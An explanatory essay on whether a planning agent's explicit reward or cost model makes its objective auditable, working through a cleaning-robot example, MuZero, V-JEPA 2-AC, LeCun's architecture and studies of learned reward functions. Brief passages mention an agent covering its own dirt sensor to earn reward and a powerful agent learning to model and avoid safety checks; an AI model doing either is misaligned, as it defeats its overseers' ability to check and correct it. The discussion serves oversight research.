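# Does an explicit reward model make a planning agent's objective easier to audit?

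## What are the parts of a planning agent, and what would it mean to audit its objective?

A planning agent is an AI system that predicts the outcomes of possible courses of action, scores those outcomes, and acts on the course with the best score. Researchers build such agents mainly for games and robotics and usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A planning agent has, at least in its design, a separate component for scoring outcomes, called the reward model. A fine-tuned language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, instead uses one large network to produce the next piece of text directly from the text so far, and whatever values it has are spread through that network's weights.

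The separation interests people who want to know what goals an AI system pursues. Supporters argue that it puts the agent's goals in one place, where people can read, test and change them. Critics answer that the agent's other learned parts and its prediction errors also affect what it pursues, so an agent with a clear reward model can still pursue something else. How far each side is right depends on what each part does when the agent makes a choice, and on what counts as an audit.

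### One decision by a cleaning robot

A cleaning robot is in a kitchen with a dirty floor. The living room, two moves away, is dirtier. The robot can scrub the kitchen floor (plan A) or drive to the living room (plan B), and it uses five components to choose between them.

A planning agent's world model predicts what follows from a state and an action. For a cleaning robot, it might predict that scrubbing a patch of kitchen floor will leave the patch clean and the robot still in the kitchen. The agent's reward model scores a state or step by how desirable it is, for example by giving 1 for a step that cleans a patch of floor and 0 for a step that only moves the robot. A programmer may have written that rule in code, or a neural network may have learned it from data. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which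 introduced the game-playing agent MuZero, describes the classical model of an environment as consisting of just these two parts.

Simulation has to stop somewhere, though. The planning horizon, written $H$, is the number of steps the robot simulates, and anything that happens afterwards needs a stand-in. The value function, or critic, provides one: it is a learned estimate of all the reward still to come from a given state. A policy is a learned mapping from the present situation straight to an action, something like a habit (in a dirty kitchen, scrub). The planner is the search procedure that proposes action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted score:

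$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t}\, \hat{r}_t \; + \; \gamma^{H}\, V(s_H)$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and $V(s_H)$ is the value of the last simulated state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) scores candidate plans for simulated robots this way, except that its value function takes a final action as well as a final state. It adds the value term because a planner that counts only the rewards inside its horizon finds plans that are best in the short run but probably not overall.

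In an example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 2$, plan A earns a reward of 1 at each of its two steps and ends in a kitchen with a little dirt left, a state worth 2. Plan B earns no reward on the way and ends in the living room, a state worth 3.

$$\text{A: } 1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 2 = 3.52 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 3 = 2.43$$

The robot picks A. An engineer chose $\gamma$ and $H$. The reward model produced the two 1s and the two 0s, and the value function produced the 2 and the 3. Both components scored states that the world model had predicted.

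Real planners consider far more than two plans. A common search procedure, the cross-entropy method, draws action sequences at random from a bell curve, scores them all, moves the curve towards the best scorers and draws again. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used five rounds of 500 candidates each in one test. The agent then carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence, observes the result and plans again, so a robot that picks plan A is committed to only one scrub.

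The list of candidate plans also matters, because the planner can't choose a plan it never proposes, however high the reward model would have scored it. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) restricted their robot arm to moves of at most about 13 centimetres at a time, because larger moves were relatively unlike the data on which they had trained the world model. That limit affects what the arm does but isn't part of the score.

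### Rewards in training and rewards at the moment of choice

A training reward shapes an agent's weights while it learns. A decision-time reward contributes to the score of every plan the agent considers, each time it chooses. An agent may have either or both, so an auditor who reads a reward function needs to know which kind it is.

Suppose the robot's owner now wants the kitchen left alone, and an engineer edits the reward model so that scrubbing there earns 0. Plan A falls to 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, below plan B's 2.43, so at its next decision the robot drives to the living room. (The 2 still reflects the old rule, because nobody has retrained the value function.) A robot that has the same components but acts on its policy alone would keep scrubbing the kitchen after the same edit until somebody retrained it, because the reward affects its choices only through training.

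According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the reward model "can be part of the search process at planning time" when an agent has an explicit model of its environment. The agent can then reject a bad outcome it has never brought about, if the reward model scores unfamiliar states accurately.

Published agents differ considerably in what selects the action at run time. The simplest is PETS, by Chua and colleagues, which learns only a world model and has no policy or value function. It picks the action sequence with the highest total predicted reward, averaged over simulated futures.

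In V-JEPA 2-AC, the system of Assran and colleagues, the user supplies an image of the desired end state. The planner searches for the movements whose predicted result is closest to that image, once a video network has encoded both. Engineers call this distance a cost, which is a decision-time reward with the sign flipped, and the planner computes it at every step. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as planning "without any task-specific training or reward". That description fits the training, since nobody rewarded the arm for completing a task, but not the planning.

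TD-MPC2 uses the robot's whole formula, adding predicted rewards to the value of the last state. It dates from 2023, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still places it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, which covers tasks such as moving joints.

MuZero searches a tree of possible moves. At each branch it favours moves that have scored well so far, with a bonus for moves that have a high probability under its policy. The bonus shrinks as the search returns to the same move. At the edge of the tree, MuZero adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the value of the last state, which is the same formula the robot used. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, it samples an action based on how often the search visited each move.

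DreamerV3, the agent described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), has a world model, a reward predictor and a critic, much like the other agents. It uses the reward predictor and critic to train its policy on sequences of events predicted by its world model. When it acts, it samples from the policy "without lookahead planning", so strictly speaking it is not a planning agent at run time.

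| Agent | What selects the action at run time | Is there a decision-time reward or cost? |
|---|---|---|
| PETS, by Chua and colleagues | Planning on predicted reward alone | Yes, for every simulated step |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, by Assran and colleagues | Planning on predicted cost alone | Yes, the distance of the predicted end state from a goal image |
| TD-MPC2, by Hansen and colleagues | Planning on predicted reward plus a value function | Yes, up to the horizon |
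| MuZero, by Schrittwieser and colleagues | Tree search guided by policy and value function | Yes, along each path of the search |
| DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues | Policy alone | No, only a training reward |

Agents that consult a reward model also differ in how separate it is from their other parts, so a reward model drawn as its own box in a diagram may not correspond to a distinct set of weights. In PETS, the reward function is separate from everything the agent learns. In MuZero, a single learned network outputs both the reward and the next state, so it serves as both reward model and world model. Hansen and colleagues give TD-MPC2 a distinct reward function but train it jointly with the world model and the value function, and all three take the same learned summary of the robot's situation as input.

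### Stated and effective objectives

An agent's stated objective is what its reward model scores as desirable, while its effective objective is what its choices favour, whichever component produces the preference. In the kitchen the two agree, since the reward model scores clean floor highly and the robot cleans the floor. They would differ if, for example, the value function had learned too high a value for the hallway beside the charger. The robot would then keep drifting into the hallway, even though its reward model gives no reward for being there.

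DeepMind researchers drew a similar distinction some years ago in the first post on the company's safety research blog, which *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* attributes to Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. According to a summary in Analytics India Magazine, they distinguished the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the blueprint used to build the system) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves). The stated objective roughly corresponds to the design specification, and the effective objective to the revealed specification.

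An audit of an objective, in the sense used here, aims to establish what an agent pursues, well enough to predict its choices in new situations and to correct them. It does not judge the wishes. Suppose the robot's reward model gives 1 for every step on which the dirt sensor reads "clean". An auditor who reads that rule can foresee the robot covering its own sensor, so the audit has gone well even though the objective is terrible.

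Arguments about planning agents often fail to separate what an agent pursues from whether it should pursue it. Yann LeCun's proposed architecture, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), gives the agent an explicit cost module. A critical post, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that the design might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem about what goes into that module. This objection concerns the module's contents, and it would stand even if everyone could read them perfectly. Hansen and colleagues make a related point about their own agent when they warn that a badly specified task reward can have unintended results that are hard to anticipate. Whose wishes should count is a further question, which Leike and colleagues leave outside the scope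 of their agenda. An auditor can also set it aside when finding out what the agent pursues.

### Four tests of an auditable objective

People who call an objective "auditable" may mean any of several things, and an objective can be auditable in some of these senses but not others. Four questions help distinguish them.

1. Location: can the auditor point to the component, or the short list of components, that determines which outcomes the agent prefers?
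2. Understanding: can a person say what that component scores high and what it scores low?
3. Prediction: given the objective and a new situation, can the auditor forecast what the agent will choose?
4. Change: if somebody edits the objective, does behaviour change in the way they expected, and only in that way?

Even when an agent has an explicit reward model, locating its objective can mean finding several parts. In the pick-and-place trials of Assran and colleagues, the planner pursued three goal images in sequence: the object in the gripper for 4 time steps, the object near its destination for 10, and the finished arrangement for the last 4. The objective was explicit, but it included all three images and their schedule, so an auditor who inspected only the final image would have missed most of it.

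An auditor can locate an objective without understanding it. Leike and colleagues use Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability, the ability to explain something or present it "in understandable terms to a human". The cleaning robot's one-line rule easily meets this definition. But a network that assigns 0.83 to one camera image and 0.79 to another may be stored in a known file, with every weight visible, and still leave the auditor with no idea why it gave those scores.

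It can also pass on both and fail on prediction. The auditor may know exactly how the robot scores a clean patch of floor and still guess its next move wrong, because a plan's score also depends on the value function and the world model's forecast. Prediction is therefore the more demanding of the two tests, and the one that bears directly on the effective objective.

The test specifies new situations because a good record in familiar ones shows little about an agent's objective. An auditor who has watched the robot scrub the kitchen every day for a month will correctly predict that it will scrub tomorrow, without looking inside it. That record is equally consistent with a robot that favours clean floors and one that avoids driving, but the two would behave differently on the first day that the kitchen was already clean. Leike and colleagues cite a general result from research on inferring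 rewards from behaviour, which is that behaviour alone does not identify a single reward function. A reward of zero everywhere is always a possible answer, since it makes all actions equally good. Inspecting the reward model directly would give an auditor evidence that observing behaviour cannot provide.

The change test makes an audit useful to whoever has to correct the agent. The robot passed a small version of this test when the edit to its reward model sent it to the living room. The phrase "and only in that way" matters because an edit that kept the robot out of the kitchen but also stopped it from crossing the kitchen to reach its charger would be a partial failure.

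None of the four tests requires proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets a higher standard of quantitative safety guarantees, based on a mathematical description of how the system affects the world, another of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. An objective could pass all four tests to a useful degree and still fall well short of that standard.

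## Why might a separate reward model make the objective easier to inspect?

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed that an AI system should learn what to achieve separately from how to achieve it. A user gives feedback on outcomes, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and an agent learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. They mainly wanted to train agents for tasks where nobody can write down a suitable reward function. Separating the reward model from the agent also gives an auditor a component to examine, because anyone who understands the reward model knows what the agent is learning to optimise.

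### Trusting the goal and the behaviour separately

Leike and colleagues say the practical benefit is that people can "split trust in the reward model from trust in the policy". Suppose the cleaning robot keeps leaving crumbs under the table. Its reward model may not count crumbs in the shade as dirt, or the robot may just be bad at reaching them. These faults need different repairs, and an engineer can find out which one it is without switching the robot on, by giving the reward model photographs of the floor with and without crumbs and comparing its scores with the owner's ratings.

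Leike and colleagues reproduce a comparison from earlier work on nine Atari games between rewards learned from people's preferences and the games' own scores. The two matched well in Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert, and badly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Auditors can therefore detect a faulty objective by testing the reward model, although a poor match doesn't show what the model rewards instead. The check is unusually easy in Atari because the game supplies a correct score for every moment of play. For an agent working in a kitchen, auditors can compare the rewards only with the owner's feedback, which covers only the situations the owner happened to rate.

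Leike and colleagues also expect the reward model to be easier to interpret and debug than the policy. This assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, a reviewer can often assess a research paper they couldn't have written. Leike and colleagues accept that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can take as much work as giving one. They think it holds if the user also wants an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to check than to produce.

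Where the assumption is true, it supports the claim that people can test a reward model more easily than a policy. They can judge an outcome themselves and compare their verdict with the reward model's score, whereas to test a policy they would have to know which action was right. That doesn't quite establish that the reward model will be easy to interpret, because a network that has learned to imitate people's judgements may still be opaque. Most people can tell whether a kitchen is clean, but that doesn't help them read the weights of a network trained on a million such judgements.

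When an outcome is too complicated for a person to judge unaided, Leike and colleagues suggest that agents trained on simpler tasks should help evaluate it. If the task is to write a novel, the helpers might summarise the plot and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues say it is an open question whether small errors by the helpers would grow into larger ones. An auditor would have to examine the helpers too, since their reports would influence what the final reward model learned to favour. A separate reward model therefore helps most on tasks that people can already judge unaided.

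Leike and colleagues describe a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward model and the reward function that an ideal observer would infer from what the agent does. This is close to the difference between stated and effective objectives. The gap can appear even when the reward model is correct, for instance because the agent explored too little in training, so a good reward model doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

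### What planning adds

Leike and colleagues list four advantages of using the reward model during planning. All four require the model to be accurate about states the agent has never visited.

The agent can reject bad outcomes that it has never brought about, and it can ask its user about outcomes that haven't happened yet. It also adapts faster when somebody changes the reward model, because it can recalculate its value estimates with the world model instead of gathering new experience. Finally, an agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward model has no incentive to tamper with its reward.

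Asking about imagined outcomes may be the most useful of these for an auditor. The user could rate each predicted state, and the auditor could compare that rating with the reward model's score before the robot acts. This depends on presenting the prediction in a form that people understand. Leike and colleagues warn that generated videos of unvisited states might miss important details or make no sense to humans, and they suggest that feedback in natural language may be more feasible.

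### LeCun's cost module

LeCun's 2022 position paper describes an agent built around this kind of planning. He wants behaviour to come from objectives inside the agent rather than from rewards supplied from outside. But his cost module does the same job as a reward model, except that the agent minimises cost instead of maximising reward.

The agent plans much like the cleaning robot. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor module acts as the planner, revising a sequence of actions to lower the total cost of the predicted states, either by following the slope of the cost or by another search method. The agent stores the states and their costs in a short-term memory.

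The cost of a state $s$ has two parts:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

$$IC(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\, IC_i(s) \qquad\qquad TC(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

$IC$ is the intrinsic cost, which engineers hard-wire and training does not change. Each term $IC_i$ represents one basic drive. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and low battery power, among others. $TC$ is the trainable critic, a value function that learns from the stored states and costs to predict future intrinsic cost. It can also represent subgoals. The weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ set how much each term counts.

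This layout suits an auditor because the objective is a sum of named terms, each of which engineers could test separately, and the agent can't change the intrinsic ones through learning. LeCun insists on keeping those terms fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He also argues that writing an objective is much simpler and more robust than programming the behaviour, since the agent can adapt when conditions change. An auditor would have one formula to examine rather than a rule for every situation.

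A fixed formula can still take learned inputs. The intrinsic cost gets its description of the world from the perception module or, for future states, from the world model. A term for low battery power may need little more than one number, but LeCun also suggests a term that makes the agent feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans, which requires a component that recognises joy. If that component classifies bared teeth as joy, the term will reward the agent for perceiving bared teeth, even though the formula hasn't changed. Choosing terms that would make such an agent safe is a separate problem, which Steven Byrnes raised in his reply to LeCun.

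### Why the configurator matters

A module called the configurator takes input from every other module and prepares the agent for the task at hand, partly by setting the weight of each cost term. An auditor who knows the terms but not their weights can't tell which outcome the agent will prefer.

Setting aside the critic, suppose the cleaning robot has two intrinsic terms, one for dirt and one for heat. Plan A leaves the floor almost clean but puts the robot beside a hot oven, so its dirt cost is 0.1 and its heat cost is 0.8. Plan B leaves more dirt but keeps the robot away from the oven, so its dirt cost is 0.6 and its heat cost is 0.1.

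| Weights set by the configurator | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt 1, heat 1 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | B, away from the oven |
| Dirt 3, heat 1 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9 | A, beside the oven |

Tripling the weight on dirt was enough to send the robot to the oven, even though the engineers' two terms and the weight on heat did not change.

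LeCun suggests that the configurator should adjust the intrinsic cost only in simple ways, such as changing the weights of a sum, because more complex changes could make the agent's basic drives hard to control. Those drives include "cost terms that implement safety guardrails". The critic could be more flexible. But even simple changes to the weights can reverse a choice, as the oven example shows, so an auditor would also want to know the range each weight can take.

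Besides affecting the weights, the configurator primes the perception module to pick out whatever matters for the current task, and a heat term can't respond to heat that perception has left out. The configurator also sets subgoals. In the hierarchical version of the design, a higher level of the agent plans in abstract steps, and each step becomes a target that a lower level tries to reach at the least cost. Some of the costs that drive the robot's movements would therefore be created only during planning, so an auditor could record them but couldn't read them in advance.

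LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals, and he calls it the "most mysterious" module of the proposal. In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a 2022 post, Ivan Vendrov describes the configurator as the only means by which humans could change the agent's motivations. If Vendrov is right, the module most important for correcting the agent is the one LeCun specifies in the least detail.

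### Safe by design

By 2024 LeCun was summing up the safety case for this kind of agent as "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning changes a model's weights with further training, and developers have to hope that the good behaviour carries over to new situations. A guardrail in a planning agent's cost module contributes to the score of every plan the agent considers, including plans for situations that nobody foresaw.

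The formula supports part of this claim. The agent consults the guardrail at every decision, but it may still choose a plan that violates it, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain on one term can offset a loss on another. Leike and colleagues similarly note that bigger rewards later on can outweigh large negative rewards, and that errors in the agent's model of the world could make this worse. They suggest learning side-constraints that block certain actions outright. People must then also understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. A robot that rejected every plan with a heat cost above 0.5 would avoid the oven however much dirt was there, provided its world model predicted the heat correctly.

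Unlike LeCun, Yoshua Bengio recommends building predictors that have no goals. An auditor of such a system would have no cost module to read, but would still want evidence that training hadn't produced a goal.

### Checking the plan as well as the goal

People can also inspect a planning agent's plan. Vendrov argues that interpretability becomes much easier in LeCun's architecture because the agent plans explicitly with a world model that only predicts. If people can understand the world model's internal states, they can see what the agent is about to do, and could check its plan for catastrophic states before it acts.

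For the cleaning robot, the check would come after planning and before the robot moves. A separate program or a person would look through the planner's best plan and its predicted states for a soaked electrical socket or a child in the robot's path. Leike and colleagues similarly suggest splitting a policy into a part that writes a human-readable plan and a part that carries it out, so that a user can approve the plan in between. With either check, people can stop a bad plan without knowing why the agent chose it.

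One commenter on Vendrov's post goes further and argues that explicit planning gives a clear causal explanation for each action, which is that the agent predicted it would lead to a particular low-cost state. The commenter concedes that the state may be hard to decode, but expects decoding it to be much easier than working out an agent's aim from the activations of a policy network. Another commenter objects that the cost function is defined over the agent's learned concepts, so people may be able to calculate a cost without understanding what it means.

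Vendrov acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model the safety checks and avoid them, although he thinks the transparent structure gives the defender a big advantage. He also expects most of the properties that matter for safety to emerge from interactions between the parts. He compares such systems to self-driving cars, which still need massive testing in varied conditions even though engineers can understand and debug their components one at a time. An auditor who understood every module might therefore still fail the prediction test.

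More fundamentally, he isn't sure that the world model, actor, cost and configurator will stay separate, especially if developers train the whole system end to end. The world model or the configurator might then start to learn a policy of its own. For example, a world model that adjusts its weights whenever the robot does badly at cleaning could learn to predict that every route through the hallway fails, because that prediction keeps the robot in the kitchen, where it scores well. The robot would then avoid the hallway even though the cost module has no entry for it.

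All the modules in LeCun's design are differentiable, so the cost can send correction signals back through the world model and perception for learning as well as planning. Training the parts separately reduces the risk that the cost will shape what the other modules learn, and gives an auditor some reason to believe that a component trained only to predict does only that.

### A robot arm whose goal is a picture

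The system that Assran and colleagues built to control a robot arm is the clearest working example of a planner whose objective people can identify, because it relies on predicted cost alone. The system, V-JEPA 2-AC, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model proposed by LeCun that predicts a learned summary of the next images rather than the images themselves. Assran and colleagues trained its video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot footage.

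The planner chooses the actions that minimise

$$\mathcal{E} = \left\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \right\rVert_1$$

$z$ is the encoded camera image, $s$ is the gripper's position and whether it is open, and $a_{1:T}$ is a candidate sequence of $T$ actions. $P$ is the predicted encoding after those actions, and $z_g$ is the encoding of the goal image. Each encoding is a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers per patch, or 360,448 numbers in total. The cost is the sum of the absolute differences between $P$ and $z_g$.

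Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that don't appear in its training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm always reached a target position. It picked up and correctly placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. On the separate grasping task, it succeeded in only 65% of trials with the cup and 25% with the box. The system planned only one step ahead, which was enough because people had divided the longer tasks into intermediate pictures. Without those pictures, pick-and-place would require planning further ahead, which lets prediction errors accumulate and makes the number of possible plans grow exponentially.

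An engineer can learn a good deal about this objective because the goal is a photograph, the formula is one line, and the cost of any action can be calculated before the arm moves. Assran and colleagues calculated it for a reaching task in which the correct move was 0.1 units in one direction. The cost was lowest at about 0.05 units in that direction, so minimizing it would move the arm the right way but only about half as far as needed.

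A separately trained decoder also turns the predicted encodings back into pictures. For the same sequence of movements, it showed the cup moving with the gripper when the gripper was closed and staying where it was when the gripper was open. In another test, it showed the cup slightly lower than it really ended up. Decoding predictions in this way is an early version of the plan inspection that Vendrov describes. However, the pictures are blurry, partly because the decoder is simple, and they may not show every difference that affects the cost.

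A person can't tell from the formula which differences between the scene and the goal photograph matter. Suppose the photograph shows a cup on a plate, with a towel in the background. The user may care only about the cup, but the formula can't express that. It compares the whole encoded scene with the encoded photograph, and the encoder's training determines how much a displaced towel counts compared with a displaced cup. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it more natural to state goals in other forms, such as language.

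Later work shows how much depends on the encoder. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, point out that training a model to predict encodings doesn't explicitly encourage it to keep the information a robot needs for control. They added an inverse dynamics objective, which concerns working out which action connects two states, and a state alignment objective, which is meant to complement it. Planning success was higher with both than with inverse dynamics alone on all four of their benchmark tasks. Better predictions may explain some of that gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on the distance. Still, if an encoding lacks information about an object's position, a distance computed from that encoding can't depend on the object's position.

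Developers can also deliberately change what the distance means. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". According to *VJEPA* (2026), the value-guided approach shapes the encodings so that distances approximate a value function for reaching the goal. The planner can still minimise a distance to the goal, but that distance now includes a learned estimate of how hard the goal will be to reach, which an auditor couldn't tell from the formula alone. *RoboJEPA* (2026) still scores its candidate plans by distance to a goal image.

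The formula and the photograph also leave much of the arm's behaviour undetermined. Assran and colleagues gave a second system, based on the video generator Cosmos, the same kind of goal-distance cost, calculated in its own encoding. In the laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos reached the target in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC completed 80% of those tasks with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos was so slow that its planner tried only a tenth as many candidates per round, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the world model from that of the amount of search. It does show that two agents with nearly the same stated objective can behave very differently.

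Moving the camera also changes the arm's behaviour. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer the direction of the arm's axes from the image, and Assran and colleagues found that its error was an almost linear function of the camera's position. They tried several positions by hand before choosing one. In the reaching tests, the arm still came within 4 centimetres of its goal, by a less efficient route, so the photograph was a good guide to the arm's final position but not to its path.

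### What has to be true

The argument for inspecting a planning agent through its reward model depends on several premises, and an auditor could test each one on a particular agent.

1. The reward model affects the agent's choices when it acts, and not only during training. An auditor can alter the reward model, leave everything else alone and see whether the choices change.
2. People who study the reward model can predict how it will rank outcomes they haven't yet seen it score. This calls for a forecasting test on new outcomes, including some that are out of distribution.
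3. The reward model responds to the features that people think it responds to. An auditor can move the towel and the cup separately and compare the effects on the score.
4. The weights and subgoals follow a known rule or stay within known limits. The test is to record them across many tasks and look for settings that switch off a guardrail.
5. The reward model decides most choices, rather than the value function or a policy. An auditor can replace or remove those components and count how many choices change.
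6. The world model is accurate about the plans that the planner selects. Average accuracy isn't enough, so the auditor should compare predicted and actual outcomes for the chosen plans in particular.
7. The world model only predicts. If an auditor gives it the same state and actions under two different goals, it should predict the same outcome both times.
8. An edit to the reward model has the intended effect on behaviour and no others. The auditor should write down the expected changes before making the edit, and then test situations where nothing ought to change.
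9. All this takes less work, or gives more reliable answers, than auditing a fine-tuned language model. A fair test would plant known objectives in both kinds of system and give auditors the same amount of time to find them.

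## Can people tell what a learned reward model rewards?

A programmer can write the reward for a simple game in one line of code, and anyone who can read the code can see what it rewards. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses a game in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal block. The reward is 1 for a move that ends on the block and 0 for every other move. This rule also covers untried situations. With two goal blocks, reaching either would earn 1, and with none, every move would earn 0.

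Michaud and colleagues then trained a neural network to reproduce the rule from examples. The network takes two 11-by-11-pixel greyscale images of the grid, from before and after a move, and outputs a number. In ordinary play its outputs closely matched the rule. But the network had learned a different rule, roughly to output 0 when a goal block is visible after the move and 1 when none is. The two rules agree in the original game because it has only one block, which disappears from the image only when the agent stands on it.

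The training was easier than it would be in most real applications. The network learned from correct rewards for an expert's moves, whereas a reward model for a household robot would have to learn from people's incomplete and sometimes mistaken feedback. An auditor who compared the network's scores with the correct ones during normal play would have approved the network.

### Finding out what the network responds to

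Michaud and colleagues found the discrepancy with a saliency map, which shows how much a network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The network depended mainly on the image from after the move, but the correct rule also needs the image from before it, because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

The researchers used the map to form an idea of what the network might have learned, then tested it on images they had edited by hand. When they removed the goal block, the network gave a score close to 1, as if the agent had reached the goal. When they added a second block and placed the agent on one of them, the score was close to 0. With many blocks, the score was well below zero, so the network was in effect penalising visible goal blocks.

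An auditor needs both saliency maps, which are quick to make but only suggest hypotheses, and edited inputs, which take longer to prepare but can test those hypotheses. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) warned in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that the explanations people draw from saliency maps of game-playing agents are often subjective and impossible to falsify.

Michaud and colleagues also examined reward models for two Atari games by blurring one region of the screen at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball's position mattered most. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display mattered most. That display changes in the same frame as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by checking whether those pixels have changed. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this shortcut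 to work. When they deleted the score displays, the Breakout model's outputs stayed the same, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

An auditor can't predict how an agent trained on a reward model will behave just from knowing what the model responds to. In a version of the grid game with two permanent goal blocks, the network's outputs were badly wrong, yet a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the correct rewards. The likely reason is that the agent still hides either block by standing on it, which raises the network's output from slightly negative to about 0. The agent needs only that difference to learn where to go.

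The same network could fail completely in another grid. Michaud and colleagues imagine one with an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The network would give a high score for touching the object, even though the agent would then have no goal left to reach.

The Atari results were no easier to predict from the saliency maps. Without the score display, a policy trained on the noisy Seaquest model earned 540 points, or 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned. In Breakout, where the reward model seemed to depend on the right thing, the policy earned 90 points, or 35%. Some of that shortfall may come from the policy training rather than the reward model. Still, an auditor ranking the two models by their maps would have expected the Breakout model to do better.

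Michaud and colleagues explain that these tools treat every change in output as equally important. But multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 changes every output without changing the best behaviour, while swapping the scores of the best and second-best states may change the outputs very little and still send the agent to a different state.

### When several rewards fit the same data

The grid network went wrong because its training examples couldn't distinguish between two rules. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of this problem. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent chooses A, as the user wants, as long as A is reachable. If A becomes unreachable, the agent chooses C, the outcome the user likes least. Watching it choose A, however many times, would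 not reveal the error.

In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest a way to catch such errors before they affect behaviour. In their example, a self-driving car learns from drivers who always stop for a pedestrian walking dogs. The data include no dogs on their own. Several rewards fit these data: one for stopping for pedestrians, one for stopping only when a pedestrian and dogs appear together, one for stopping when either appears, and one for stopping for any object, including a plastic bag.

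A tester picks a situation from the training data, such as the pedestrian with dogs, and asks for an explanation of its reward. The system reports how much each feature contributed. If the dogs contributed almost nothing, the tester can tell that the car may not stop for a dog alone, even without having thought to test that case. The tester then rejects the explanation, and the system offers one from another reward function that fits the data. The tester's choice between the two explanations narrows down the possible reward functions.

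This works when the inputs have names like "pedestrian" and "dog" and the tester knows which ones should matter. A camera image has no such list of named inputs. Developers can also make a reward function readable from the start by learning it as a decision tree or a set of logical rules. But *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) reports that readable forms can reduce performance, and it instead explains reward functions after training.

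### Different rewards can mean the same thing

A further difficulty is that two reward functions can give different numbers for nearly every step and still favour the same behaviour. The standard example is potential shaping. Let $\Phi$, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. The shaped reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

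where $r$ is the original reward and $a$ the action. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best long-run behaviour unchanged. As Gleave and colleagues explain, this holds whatever the environment's dynamics and starting states, provided the discount factor stays the same.

The reason is that almost everything cancels. Over $H$ steps, the shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^H\,\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

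because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. All plans start from the agent's present state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for each of them and can't affect the choice. If the agent considers an endless future and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ shrinks towards zero as well.

A planner that stops after a few steps keeps that last term. The cleaning robot plans two steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$, and chose to scrub the kitchen (plan A, 3.52) rather than drive to the living room (plan B, 2.43). Suppose an engineer adds a potential of 2 to the state where plan B ends and 0 everywhere else. The move into that state now earns an extra 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is discounted to 1.62 because it comes on the second step. This raises plan B's score to 4.05, so the robot drives to the living room.

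The robot receives an extra reward of 1.8 when it enters the state and loses 2 when it leaves, so it gains nothing in the long run. But the two-step simulation includes the gain and not the loss.

A value function trained on the shaped reward would include the repayment. If $V$ is the correct value function for the original reward, the correct one for the shaped reward is

$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$$

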